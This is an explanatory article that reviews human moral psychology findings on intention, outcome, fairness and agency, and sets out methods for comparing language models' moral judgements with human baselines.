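# Testing language models' moral judgements against human moral psychology

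## What do people weigh when they judge an act fair, wrong or blameworthy?

Experiments in moral psychology suggest that when people judge whether an act was fair, wrong or blameworthy, they often weigh what the actor meant to bring about (the intention), what happened (the outcome), and how far the actor seems able to plan, choose and cause events (perceived agency). In recent years researchers have given the same stories and bargaining games to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models' answers with people's. These comparisons matter partly because some psychologists have proposed using language models in place of human participants, and because developers want to know whether a system's moral judgements resemble those of its users. The comparisons depend on the human findings, which are less uniform than a short summary suggests.

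A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. To get a moral judgement from it, a researcher sends it a vignette (a short story), a question about the story and a rating scale, and records the reply. The model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. Researchers therefore often ask the same question many times and treat the replies roughly like answers from a group of people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran eight published studies on four models in this way. They took no position on whether the models have beliefs or intuitions in the human sense.

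### Intention crossed with outcome

People will mostly forgive a hunter who aims at a bird and hits a companion, but not one who aims at the companion. Young and Saxe (2011) use this pair to show how much intention matters when the injury is the same. Varying the outcome as well gives four cases: no harm meant or done, an accident, a failed attempt, and an intended harm that succeeds. Researchers learn the most from accidents and failed attempts, because intention and outcome conflict in these cases and a judge has to favour one over the other.

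Most later work builds on an experiment in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008). It has a factorial design, which varies several features of a story independently to separate their effects. In one story, Jenny has to weld metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld, and in whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the partner or thinks the weld will cause no injury. The outcome also varies. In some versions the hot metal burns the partner's hand, and in others the partner happens to let go in time.

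That makes eight versions of Jenny's story, and Cushman did the same for seven other settings, making 64 stories. Volunteers on a Harvard website each read eight of them, one from each setting and one for each combination of features, so nobody read the same story with both endings. Each volunteer answered only one kind of question: how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment. Each of the four questions went to 160 people.

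Cushman split intention into belief and desire because philosophers disagree about what makes an act intentional. On a standard definition, the actor must both want the result and foresee it. He varied the two separately to see which one people care about more. The table shows what share of the variation in average ratings within a setting each feature accounted for.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
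|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether Jenny burned her partner made little difference to how wrong people thought her behaviour was, but it made a good deal of difference to how much they blamed her or wanted her punished. Wrongness and blame differed most in failed attempts, where Jenny meant to burn her partner but the partner let go. People then reduced their blame much more than their ratings of wrongness. An accidental burn also raised blame more than it raised ratings of wrongness. Even for blame, though, Jenny's belief mattered more than twice as much as the outcome.

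Cushman describes two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both skid off an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. The other hits a girl playing in the snow and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Most people would say the two men behaved equally badly, but few would want them to receive the same sentence.

Belief also outweighed desire for all four questions. In Cushman's example, feeding a guest a cake that you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you have no wish to hurt the guest, but merely hoping that the cake is poisoned, with no reason to think so, does not seem to make serving it wrong.

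Cushman's participants blamed people for failed attempts to cause harm. The person's beliefs, the person's desires and the outcome each contributed to blame largely separately, and their effects added up. These results conflict with attribution theory, an older tradition in psychology, which held that people first ask whether someone caused a harm and consider intention only if the answer is yes. On that account, a failed attempt should earn no blame.

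Cushman proposed instead that people use two processes when they judge an act. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the mental state of the person who did it. Judgements of wrongness depend only on the second process, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both. A further experiment tested an odd consequence of this proposal. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner with a piece of hot metal, but the partner lets go of it in time, then picks up a different hot piece and gets burnt anyway. People will look for the cause of the burn and find that it wasn't Jenny, so they should blame her *less* than if nobody had been hurt.

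People assigned less blame and punishment for a failed attempt to cause harm when the harm came about by another route. In this version of the experiment, whether the actor caused the harm accounted for 56% of the variation in blame, compared with 22% for outcome in the original version. Belief mattered more when the actor had caused the harm than when she had not. Ratings of wrongness dropped slightly overall, but how much they depended on belief, desire and outcome hardly changed.

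A rival explanation is that outcomes affect judgements by changing how negligent a person seems. The story states that Jenny did not expect a burn, but not whether she should have, so a reader who learns of the burn may conclude that she was careless. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when people take a wrongdoer's mind into account, reports growing support for this view. It cites work by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who found that observers inferred more carelessness from a worse result, but also imposed stiffer penalties for it even after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness.

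Negligence explains judgements of accidents well, but it explains less about the failed attempts in Cushman's data. Jenny meant to cause the burn, so whether she took enough care was not in question, yet people still blamed her less when she failed. It seems likely that both accounts are partly right, and that people judge accidents largely by inferring carelessness but also respond directly to harm, especially when deciding on punishment.

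The percentages in the table also depend on the particular stories used. Jenny's thoughts are spelled out, and the injury is a burnt hand. If the stories had left her thoughts vague, or had ended in a death half the time, the percentages would presumably have shifted towards outcome. Kupfer and colleagues similarly point out that most experiments in the field use simple stories with plainly stated mental states, while in real wrongdoing mental states are seldom so clear.

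### When minds count for less

Kupfer and colleagues review the factors that affect how much weight people give to intention, including age. Children of about three often blame accidents as much as deliberate harm. By four or five they are less inclined to call an accident naughty, but they still punish by outcome until around seven. Between the ages of about 60 and 90, people become harsher on accidents again and infer more carelessness. The researchers interpret this as a change in priorities more than in ability, since young children often judge by outcome even when they understand what the person meant to do.

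Distraction has a similar effect on adults. Participants who judge an act while doing a second mental task can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they judge accidents more harshly than undistracted participants do. The extra task does not change how they judge failed attempts. A plausible reason is that excusing an accident takes effort, because people must override their reaction to visible harm.

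People also weigh who did the act and what type of offence it was. In one American study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, strong partisans gave less weight to an excuse, such as an accident or self-defence, when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Young and Saxe found that intent counted for more in judgements of harm than in judgements of purity violations such as incest, where ignorance was a weaker excuse.

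People cut blame sharply when a bad result was beyond someone's control, but they don't cut praise in the same way when a good result was equally uncontrolled. Praise does vary with motive, the actor's reason for wanting the result. Someone who helps out of concern gets more credit than someone who helps for gain.

The review explains these findings with a cost-benefit account, on which people consider a wrongdoer's mental state when doing so is worth the effort and otherwise rely on outcomes. The account fits the findings on distraction well. It is looser elsewhere, because almost any pattern could be described after the fact as a sensible trade-off between costs and benefits. The review also acknowledges that few studies have directly tested whether closeness to a wrongdoer changes how people judge the wrongdoer's mental state.

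### Side effects and hindsight

People weigh intention when they judge an act, but Joshua Knobe's chairman experiment, published in 2003, suggests that their moral judgement can also affect whether they see an intention at all. Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president proposes a new programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he cares only about profit, not the environment, and approves the programme, which then harms the environment. Other passers-by read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

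Most participants (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, even though he knows just as much and cares just as little in both stories. This pattern is called the side-effect effect. People tend to call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional and a matching helpful one unintentional.

In Cushman's terms, foresight seems to be enough for an act to count as intentional when the act is blameworthy, but not when it is praiseworthy. This was another reason he varied belief and desire separately and left the word "intentional" out of the stories. Philosophers and psychologists still argue over what the effect means, and the percentages alone are not enough to settle the question. Moral disapproval may distort an otherwise factual judgement, or the ordinary idea of acting intentionally may have a moral element built in.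 A third possibility is that observers learn something about a person's attitudes when the person goes ahead despite a reason to stop, but not when the side effect is a welcome bonus.

Judgements of a person's character can similarly affect what people infer about that person's state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Mark Alicke in which a driver speeds home and causes an accident. Readers thought him more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present, though the driving and the crash were identical.

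How an act turns out can also change how people judge it, even when the person's conduct and knowledge are the same. This is called an outcome effect. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń studied such effects in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, published in 2023 as *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*. Participants read about someone whose conduct ended either harmlessly or badly. After a bad ending, they thought the harm had been more probable all along. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Because they thought the harm had been more probable, they judged the person more negligent and therefore more culpable.

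Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways to weaken the chain, including showing each participant both endings. Most of the effects shrank when people could see that the conduct was the same and only luck differed. This result affects how to interpret everything above, because Cushman's volunteers never saw the same story with its other ending.

The side-by-side answers may not be people's real opinion. Seeing two endings together tends to encourage consistency, and some participants may be giving the answer they think the researchers want. People also judge one accident at a time in everyday life. Researchers therefore have two legitimate sets of human answers to the same story, with a pronounced outcome effect when participants see one ending and a much smaller effect when they see both. The choice between them could change the result of a comparison with a language model. Whether the effect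 counts as a mistake is a separate and partly philosophical question.

### Fairness in economic games

Fairness judgements have their own tradition of experiments, mostly from economics. Participants divide real money, so researchers can see what people will give up for fairness as well as what they say about it. These experiments repeatedly use three games.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2007) reanalyses data from an experiment in which 26 players each divided $10. Six gave nothing, six gave half, and the other 14 gave amounts in between.

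In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, neither gets anything. Responders often give up money by rejecting low offers, whereas a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

In a *third-party punishment* experiment, an observer watches one player divide money with another and may spend some of their own money to reduce the divider's earnings. The observer loses nothing from the division and gains nothing by punishing. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, almost two-thirds of observers paid to punish an unequal division, and they punished more heavily when the division was more unequal.

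Responders in the ultimatum game may reject an offer because they dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or because they resent the selfish intention behind it. Sally Blount separated these two motives in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) by asking responders for the smallest amount they would accept. Some believed that another participant who stood to gain from the division would set it, and others believed that a random device would. Responders were willing to accept less from the device, so the same low offer offended them less when nobody had chosen it for selfish reasons.

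Removing the person altogether is a rather drastic way to remove intention. A neater method is to keep the person and change the options. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used cut-down ultimatum games in which the proposer had only two possible offers. One was always 8/2, eight for the proposer and two for the responder. The other changed from game to game. Each responder stated in advance what he or she would do with either offer, so there is an answer to the 8/2 split from all 45 responders in every game. Cox and colleagues reproduce the counts:

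| The proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Rejected 8/2, of 45 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 20 | 44.4% |
| 2/8 | 12 | 26.7% |
| None: both options were 8/2 | 8 | 17.8% |
| 10/0 | 4 | 8.9% |

The offer is the same in each row, but responders were five times as likely to reject it when the proposer had passed over an even split as when the only alternative was to keep everything. If people cared only about who ends up with what, the four rejection rates would be equal. In the 2/8 row, the proposer could have been more generous, but only by taking the smaller share, and responders apparently did not expect that much.

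Intentions don't explain every rejection either. Eight people rejected 8/2 even though the proposer had no choice, and therefore no intention to object to. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, take this as a sign that dislike of inequality is a second motive alongside the response to intentions. The numbers are small, and the last two rows differ by only four people, which could be chance. The difference between the top and bottom rows is much harder to attribute to chance.

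Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, found the same ordering when people gave opinions without having to pay anything. In their study, 111 students in Zurich rated the kindness of different splits of ten Swiss francs on a scale from −100 to +100. The 8/2 split scored −71.9 when the person dividing the money could have chosen any split. It scored −47.7 when the only alternative was 2/8, −31.5 when there was no alternative, and −9.1 when every alternative was worse for the recipient.

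From these ratings they built a formula, which is worth setting out because it states exactly how intention and outcome might combine. The perceived kindness of an offer is a product:

kindness = ϑ × Δ

Δ is the outcome, the recipient's share minus the other person's. For an 8/2 offer it is 2 − 8 = −6, and for an even split it is zero. The intention factor ϑ lies between 0 and 1. In the simple version of the theory, it is 1 if the person making an unequal offer could have treated the recipient better, and a smaller number ε if not. ε differs between people. Someone with ε = 0 doesn't mind an unfair offer if the proposer could not have made a better one, while someone with ε = 1 minds the inequality just as much whether or not anyone chose it. For the Zurich students as a group, the drop from −71.9 to −31.5 corresponds to an ε of a little under one half.

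The simple version of the formula misses some of what the students reported. It gives the same discount to a proposer with no alternative and to one with only nastier alternatives, although the students' ratings of the two were more than twenty points apart. It also treats a proposer who declines to take the worse share as fully to blame, which a refinement to the formula addresses. The formula multiplies intention and outcome, whereas the two added up in Cushman's stories about harm, partly because the subject matter differs. The responder resents the low offer itself, so the outcome is present in every case and intention can only scale its effect. With an attempted burning, people have something to condemn even if no one is hurt.

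### Who can be blamed, and how blame is reached

People were lenient towards Blount's random device because a device cannot be selfish. People make distinctions of this kind all the time, among babies, animals, companies and machines as well as adults. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied these distinctions by asking an online sample to compare thirteen characters, including an infant, a dog, a chimpanzee, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a robot, God and the respondent. Participants compared two characters at a time on various mental capacities, such as which was more able to feel pain or to plan.

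The answers to eighteen such questions reduced to two dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. *Agency* is the capacity to think and act, including self-control, memory, planning, communication and telling right from wrong. Respondents rated adults high on both, and the infant high on experience but low on agency. They gave God a lot of agency and little experience, and the robot some agency and almost no experience.

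The two dimensions, agency and experience, went with different moral attitudes. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment if it caused a death; the more experience they saw, the more it would have pained them to harm it. Perceived agency therefore affects who can be held responsible rather than who can be wronged. Because it depends on how the actor appears, an experimenter can vary it by changing a line in a story.

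Having these capacities is also different from acting with intention. A proposer whose two options are both 8/2 is an adult with every capacity on the list but no opportunity to use them. A random device has none of the capacities. Responders were more lenient towards both, but we can't tell from the money alone whether they had the same reason each time.

How these considerations fit together in a single judgement is the subject of a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which he set out with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe in 2014. On this theory people reach a degree of blame by working through a series of questions:

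1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify the act?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

The judge asks either the fourth question or the fifth, depending on whether the act was intentional. If it was, the judge asks about the person's reasons, which is why a surgeon who cuts someone open on purpose escapes blame and a mugger does not. If it was unintentional, the judge asks about duty and ability, so a person can still be blamed for an accident. When Jenny burns her partner without meaning to, for example, the judge asks whether a welder ought to know that metal conducts heat, and whether she had the chance to check. The questions about duty and ability also give negligence a definite place, which it lacked in Cushman's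 design.

Malle's theory can explain why people blame someone for a failed attempt even if they judge causation before intention, because the attempt is itself a violation and Jenny caused it. This eases the apparent conflict between such a sequence and Cushman's finding that belief, desire and outcome made separate contributions. The results of Cushman's later experiment look more like a sequence, because people paid more attention to belief once they had decided that Jenny caused the burn.

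Malle's wider work also helps explain why researchers throughout this literature get different answers when they use different words. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, distinguish quick evaluations of something as good or bad from judgements of what a norm allows, and both from judgements of wrongness, blame and character. The simplest come fastest, and blame builds on the others. These judgements also have different social uses. Calling an act wrong mainly marks it as a violation, while blaming someone criticises them and affects their reputation and relationships. Punishment, on this scheme, is an action that leaves the transgressor worse off, and not strictly a judgement. Two studies may therefore disagree without either being mistaken about people, if participants in one rate how bad an act was and participants in the other rate how much blame the person deserves.

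### Differences between societies

Most of the participants described above lived in the United States or Western Europe, and there is good evidence that standards of fairness vary between societies. In ultimatum games reported by CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, Kenyan farmers rejected small offers far more often than American students did, although about 90% of each group accepted 40% of the money and everyone rejected an offer of nothing. These results show that the groups differed in what they considered a decent offer, but not whether they differed in how much weight they gave to intention.

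H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested that directly in 2016, in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*. They gave 322 people in ten societies stories about wrongdoing, including theft, physical harm, poisoning and the breaking of a food taboo. Eight of the societies were small-scale groups of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. The researchers compared how severely people judged versions of a story in which the person acted on purpose with versions in which the person acted by accident.

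People in every society studied took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but how much they did so, and for which kinds of offence, varied a great deal. People in Los Angeles judged deliberate acts very differently from accidental ones, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged them almost alike. One possible explanation is "opacity of mind", a norm found in parts of the Pacific against speculating about what other people are thinking. Kupfer and colleagues list it among the cultural influences on moral judgement. People who consider it rude or futile to guess at motives may give them little weight when judging an act.

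The study covers ten places with around thirty people in each, so it can't show how the weight people give to intention varies across the world. But it is evidence against treating the pattern in Cushman's data as a fixed feature of human judgement. When researchers test a language model, the human answers they compare it with (the human baseline) usually come from people much more like Cushman's website volunteers or Knobe's New Yorkers than like the villagers of Yasawa.

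## How is a finding about people turned into a test for a language model?

A researcher can turn a finding such as Cushman's into a test by giving a model the stories people read, asking it the same question, and checking whether the same features change its answers. A difference between the model and people is informative only if both judged the same thing. Small choices about the stories, the question or the model's settings can create or hide a difference.

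### Designing the stories and the question

The researcher starts with a robust finding, meaning one that reappears with new participants and new stories. The weight people give to an actor's beliefs when judging an action is a clear example. An effect that people show only in some stories makes a poor test, because the researcher can't tell whether a model that lacks it differs from people.

The next step is to write versions of a story that differ in only one feature, so that any change in the answers must come from that feature. It is hard to change only one feature. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how models respond to changes of context in 302 short dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version makes the hostages "your family", another adds their terrified screams,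 and another adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang. They intended this last version only to spell out benefits that the original already implied, but a reader could fairly take preventing further crimes as an extra reason to kill.

Researchers therefore need to check how readers understand the stories. They can ask a factual question, such as whether Jenny expected her partner to get burnt. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, and it is just as useful with a model. If a model gets the factual question wrong, its moral judgement is evidence of how it read the story but very little evidence of how it weighs intention.

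The model must also be asked the same moral question that people answered. In Cushman's research, outcomes affected participants' judgements of blame far more than their judgements of wrongness. If a researcher asked a model how wrong each act was and compared its answers with people's ratings of blame, the model would appear to neglect outcomes even if it matched people perfectly on both questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three separate questions about the same dilemma over reporting someone: whether reporting is right, what people would actually do, and "Do you report?" Human ratings of right and wrong are a fair comparison only for the first question.

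Replacing a word in the question with a near-synonym can affect how closely models match people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used stories in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has a history of, for example, heavy drinking. When asked whether this patient was *responsible* for being denied the kidney, the models averaged 3.37 on a five-point scale, close to the human average of 3.56. When asked about another set of stories whether it was the patient's own *fault*, the models averaged 2.90 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged 4.84. The wording doesn't explain all of this gap, because some stories in the second set described a patient who could not have known the risks, which greatly lowered the models' ratings. But the models still averaged only 3.82 when the patient did know.

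The human answers should come from people who read the same words as the model, and from enough people to give a precise average. If individual ratings of a story have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or about a third of a point, which limits how closely any model can match it. People should also have seen the stories in the same arrangement as the model. Kneer and Skoczeń found that most outcome effects shrink when people see both endings, so a model that reads both endings in one conversation should be compared with people who also read both.

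### Where the stories come from

The quickest way to get stories is to reuse a published experiment word for word, as Almeida and colleagues did, because the human answers already exist and the original researchers have usually tested the stories on people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reuses one-sentence descriptions of misconduct, such as a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and people's wrongness ratings of them. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 stories from studies of when people think it is fine to break a rule. In stories about jumping a queue, the original studies varied how long the delay would be and how badly off the person would be after waiting. About 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let someone skip ahead to catch a flight that leaves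 in three hours.

One drawback of published stories is that a model's training data may include them and the human results. They also limit the researcher to the features that the original study varied and the people who took part in it.

Stories from the public are more realistic. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with the models' training data. But real conflicts differ in many ways at once, so comparing two posts can't isolate the effect of intention. The narrator is also a party to the dispute, and the commenters are self-selected.

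Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regained some control by having another language model edit the posts, for example by changing a trivial detail or retelling the story in the third person. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts. They judged that all of them kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check.

Templates give the researcher more control from the start. The researcher writes a story outline with gaps for details such as the person, the act and the harm, and a language model fills the gaps many times. This produces hundreds of stories in which the same features vary in the same way. But nobody has judged these stories yet, so the researcher has to collect new human answers. Any flaw in the template also recurs in every story.

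### OffTheRails, a test built from templates

OffTheRails, the work of Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, shows how the steps fit together. Each of its templates follows a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what brings about what. If the harm is a means, the arrows run in a chain from the act to the harm and from the harm to some good result. If the harm is a side effect, the act leads to the good result and the harm separately. The stories also vary whether the harm was avoidable and whether the person acted or merely let it happen. In one scenario Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park, which will close it to residents for a while:

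| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | The closure is a means to a better park | The closure is a side effect of the work |
| Avoidability | The park stays open if Noor does nothing | The city would have closed it anyway |
| Action | Noor renovates the park | Noor does not stop a colleague from renovating it |

Three features with two versions each make eight conditions, so writing 50 scenarios in every condition gives 400 stories. GPT-4 filled in the templates, but it could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both in one reply. Fränken and colleagues therefore generated the means and side-effect versions in separate requests and had people supervise that stage.

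The researchers used ten of the scenarios with people. In a preliminary experiment, 80 people rated how bad the harms and how good the benefits were. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones on a seven-point scale, and the ratings did not differ credibly between means and side effects. The researchers kept only the mild versions, because severe harm can outweigh every other factor in people's judgements. Another 100 people then read 16 stories each and judged whether the act was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. That gave 20 ratings for each of the 80 stories.

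Participants found the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Avoidability mattered more, lowering permissibility by an estimated 0.24, compared with 0.09 for harm as a means. Fränken and colleagues report no credible difference between acting and letting the harm happen. Their interval for permissibility, from 0.02 to 0.15, does exclude zero, but participants rated acting slightly *more* permissible, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

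They then gave the same 80 stories to two models, GPT-4 (20 replies per story) and Claude 2.1 (five). Means and avoidability shifted both models' average ratings in the same direction as people's, and neither model showed a clear difference between acting and not acting. Across stories, the models' ratings correlated with people's, but less strongly for intention than for permissibility. On the intention question, the models often avoided a judgement by giving a neutral answer, or chose the lowest rating. These models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as an early demonstration of the method.

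The result for omissions is a good argument for collecting new human answers with new stories. Earlier studies had found that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but neither the two models nor the people who read these stories showed that effect. If Fränken and colleagues had used the earlier studies as their baseline, they would have marked both models as unlike people.

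The effects were weak overall, and Fränken and colleagues suggest some reasons. Readers might assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make the closure seem less avoidable than intended. The omission stories also include a second person, the colleague, who is absent from classic dilemmas. The means stories may have a further problem, because closing a park is not obviously a means to improving it, and the story relies on the phrase "as a means to" to make it one. The researchers never asked readers whether they thought the harm was avoidable or necessary to the good result. Those two factual questions would have shown whether readers disregarded these features or didn't recognise them.

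### Getting an answer out of the model

A person gives one rating of a story, whereas a model assigns a probability to every possible rating. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by asking the question many times, or read them directly if the company that runs the model makes them available. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used both methods. To read the probabilities, they told the model to begin its reply with a number and looked at the scores it gave to each digit as the next token. The probability of rating n is

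p(n) = exp(zₙ / T) / Σ exp(zₘ / T)

where zₙ is the score for that rating, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the ratings on the scale.

Temperature can change both the spread of the answers and their average. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a rating of 5 with probability 80% and a rating of 4 with probability 20%, odds of four to one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, to sixteen to one. At 0.1 they are about a million to one, so virtually every answer is a 5 and the average rating rises from 4.8 to almost 5. Costa and colleagues used 0.1 for their main results, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, and Sauter and Schirmer used 1, so their figures for how much a model's answers vary are not directly comparable.

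Temperature can have a larger effect on decisions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) studied models acting as agents in simulated jobs and reports that temperature alone can move the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. Ratings of short stories may well be steadier.

Reading the probabilities takes less computation than asking repeatedly, but *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first token often don't match what a model goes on to write, especially when it is likely to refuse. A model might give 3 a higher probability than any other digit and still begin its reply with "I can't". Costa and colleagues found that the two methods agreed well in the models where they compared them. Reading the probabilities seems safe as long as the model begins its replies with a number, which a researcher can check by reading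 some of them.

Some companies don't reveal the probabilities, so Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had to sample Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times per dilemma, though they could read the probabilities from seven other models. Twenty replies are enough to find a model's usual answer, but about 80% of the time they would miss an answer that has a 1% probability.

Repeated replies from a model are a poor substitute for a group of people because they are often nearly identical. Counting ten matching replies as ten participants would make chance differences look significant, so Hosseini and colleagues treated each model configuration as one observation in their main comparisons.

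A researcher can get more varied answers by giving the model personas, which are short descriptions of a character to play. Costa and colleagues gave 15 models 100 personas and a questionnaire with 30 moral questions, each answered from 0 to 5. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1 point across personas. When the same persona answered again, the standard deviation was about 0.3 in the least consistent models and 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra variety comes from the personas the researcher supplied, so it does not by itself show that a model reproduces the range of human opinion.

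Many current models also have a setting that lets them write out their reasoning before they answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turned this setting on and off in five models and found that the usual verdict changed in 1% to 9% of 100 scenarios, depending on the model. The setting works differently at different companies. In Madur's test, the average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 to 2,639 tokens.

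Whether a model sees one story per conversation or several can matter more. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed only a model's earlier "yes" or "no" in a conversation and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about the same subject. The earlier answer influenced the later one in all 22 models, though few of the questions were moral ones. Hosseini and colleagues put several stories in one conversation because the human participants had judged several in one sitting. In this format the models chose to allocate the kidney at random 83% of the time, compared with 64% when each question had its own conversation. Separate conversations remove the influence of earlier answers but make the model's task less like the one people did. It is best to run both, as Hosseini and colleagues did.

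The layout of the request also affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, and 22.8% of the verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, changed 22.5%. Asking again with the same layout changed about 8%, so chance explains only part of the effect. Researchers usually average over several layouts. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) averages moral questionnaire scores from a normal and a reversed rating scale because there is no way to tell which is closer to the model's real profile. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of the question and both orders of the answers, with ten repeats of each combination, for a total of 60 replies per story.

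Finally, some replies contain no usable answer. Madur discarded 37 of 3,000 calls for this reason, too few to matter much. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post without telling them to judge it, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

How researchers count refusals can change the result. Suppose a model rates an act 7 out of 7 in ten replies and refuses to rate it in another ten. The average is 7 if the researcher drops the refusals and 5.5 if the researcher counts each as a 4, the midpoint of the scale. If the model refuses mostly when the harm is intended, counting refusals as neutral will make intention seem to matter less than it does. It helps to report refusals separately for each version of a story.

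### Comparing the answers

Most studies summarize the comparison with a measure of aggregate agreement. The most familiar is the correlation, which is 1 when the model's ratings, plotted against people's, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only how the model and people order the stories. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's rating of a story and people's.

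Yes-or-no verdicts need other measures. Jin and colleagues converted the share of people who would allow an exception into "yes" or "no", so 32% approval and 5% approval both became "no". The human answer was "yes" for only 11 of their 54 stories about damaging a neighbour's property, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. They used the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are correct with how many of the true "yes" cases it finds. Such a model would score zero on the "yes" cases. Cohen's kappa deals with a similar problem by subtracting the agreement that two sets of answers would reach by chance.

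None of these numbers shows which features moved the answers. Suppose people and three imaginary models rate four versions of a story from 0 (not wrong at all) to 8 (extremely wrong):

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm meant or done | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accident | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Failed attempt | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Intended harm | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| **Effect of intention** | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
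| **Effect of outcome** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Correlation with people** | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The effect of intention is the average rating of the two stories with a bad intention minus the average of the two without. For people this is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. The effect of outcome is the average rating of the two stories with an injury minus the average of the two without, which for people is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.

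Model A's ratings correlate perfectly with people's, although it doubles both effects. Each of its ratings is twice the human rating minus four, and rescaling ratings in this way doesn't affect the correlation. Model B swaps the two effects, so it judges an accident more harshly than a failed attempt. Its correlation is still 0.6 because it agrees with people about the two clear cases, where intention and outcome match. If the test included each clear case twice, Model B's correlation would rise to 0.78 even if its judgements stayed the same.

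Model B would have the lowest mean absolute error of the three models. Model C would have the highest, although intention and outcome affect its ratings exactly as they affect people's, and its ratings are just two points harsher throughout. Researchers can use aggregate agreement to measure how well a model predicts people's ratings, but they need the factor weights (the separate effects of intention and outcome) to tell whether the same things influence the model's ratings and people's.

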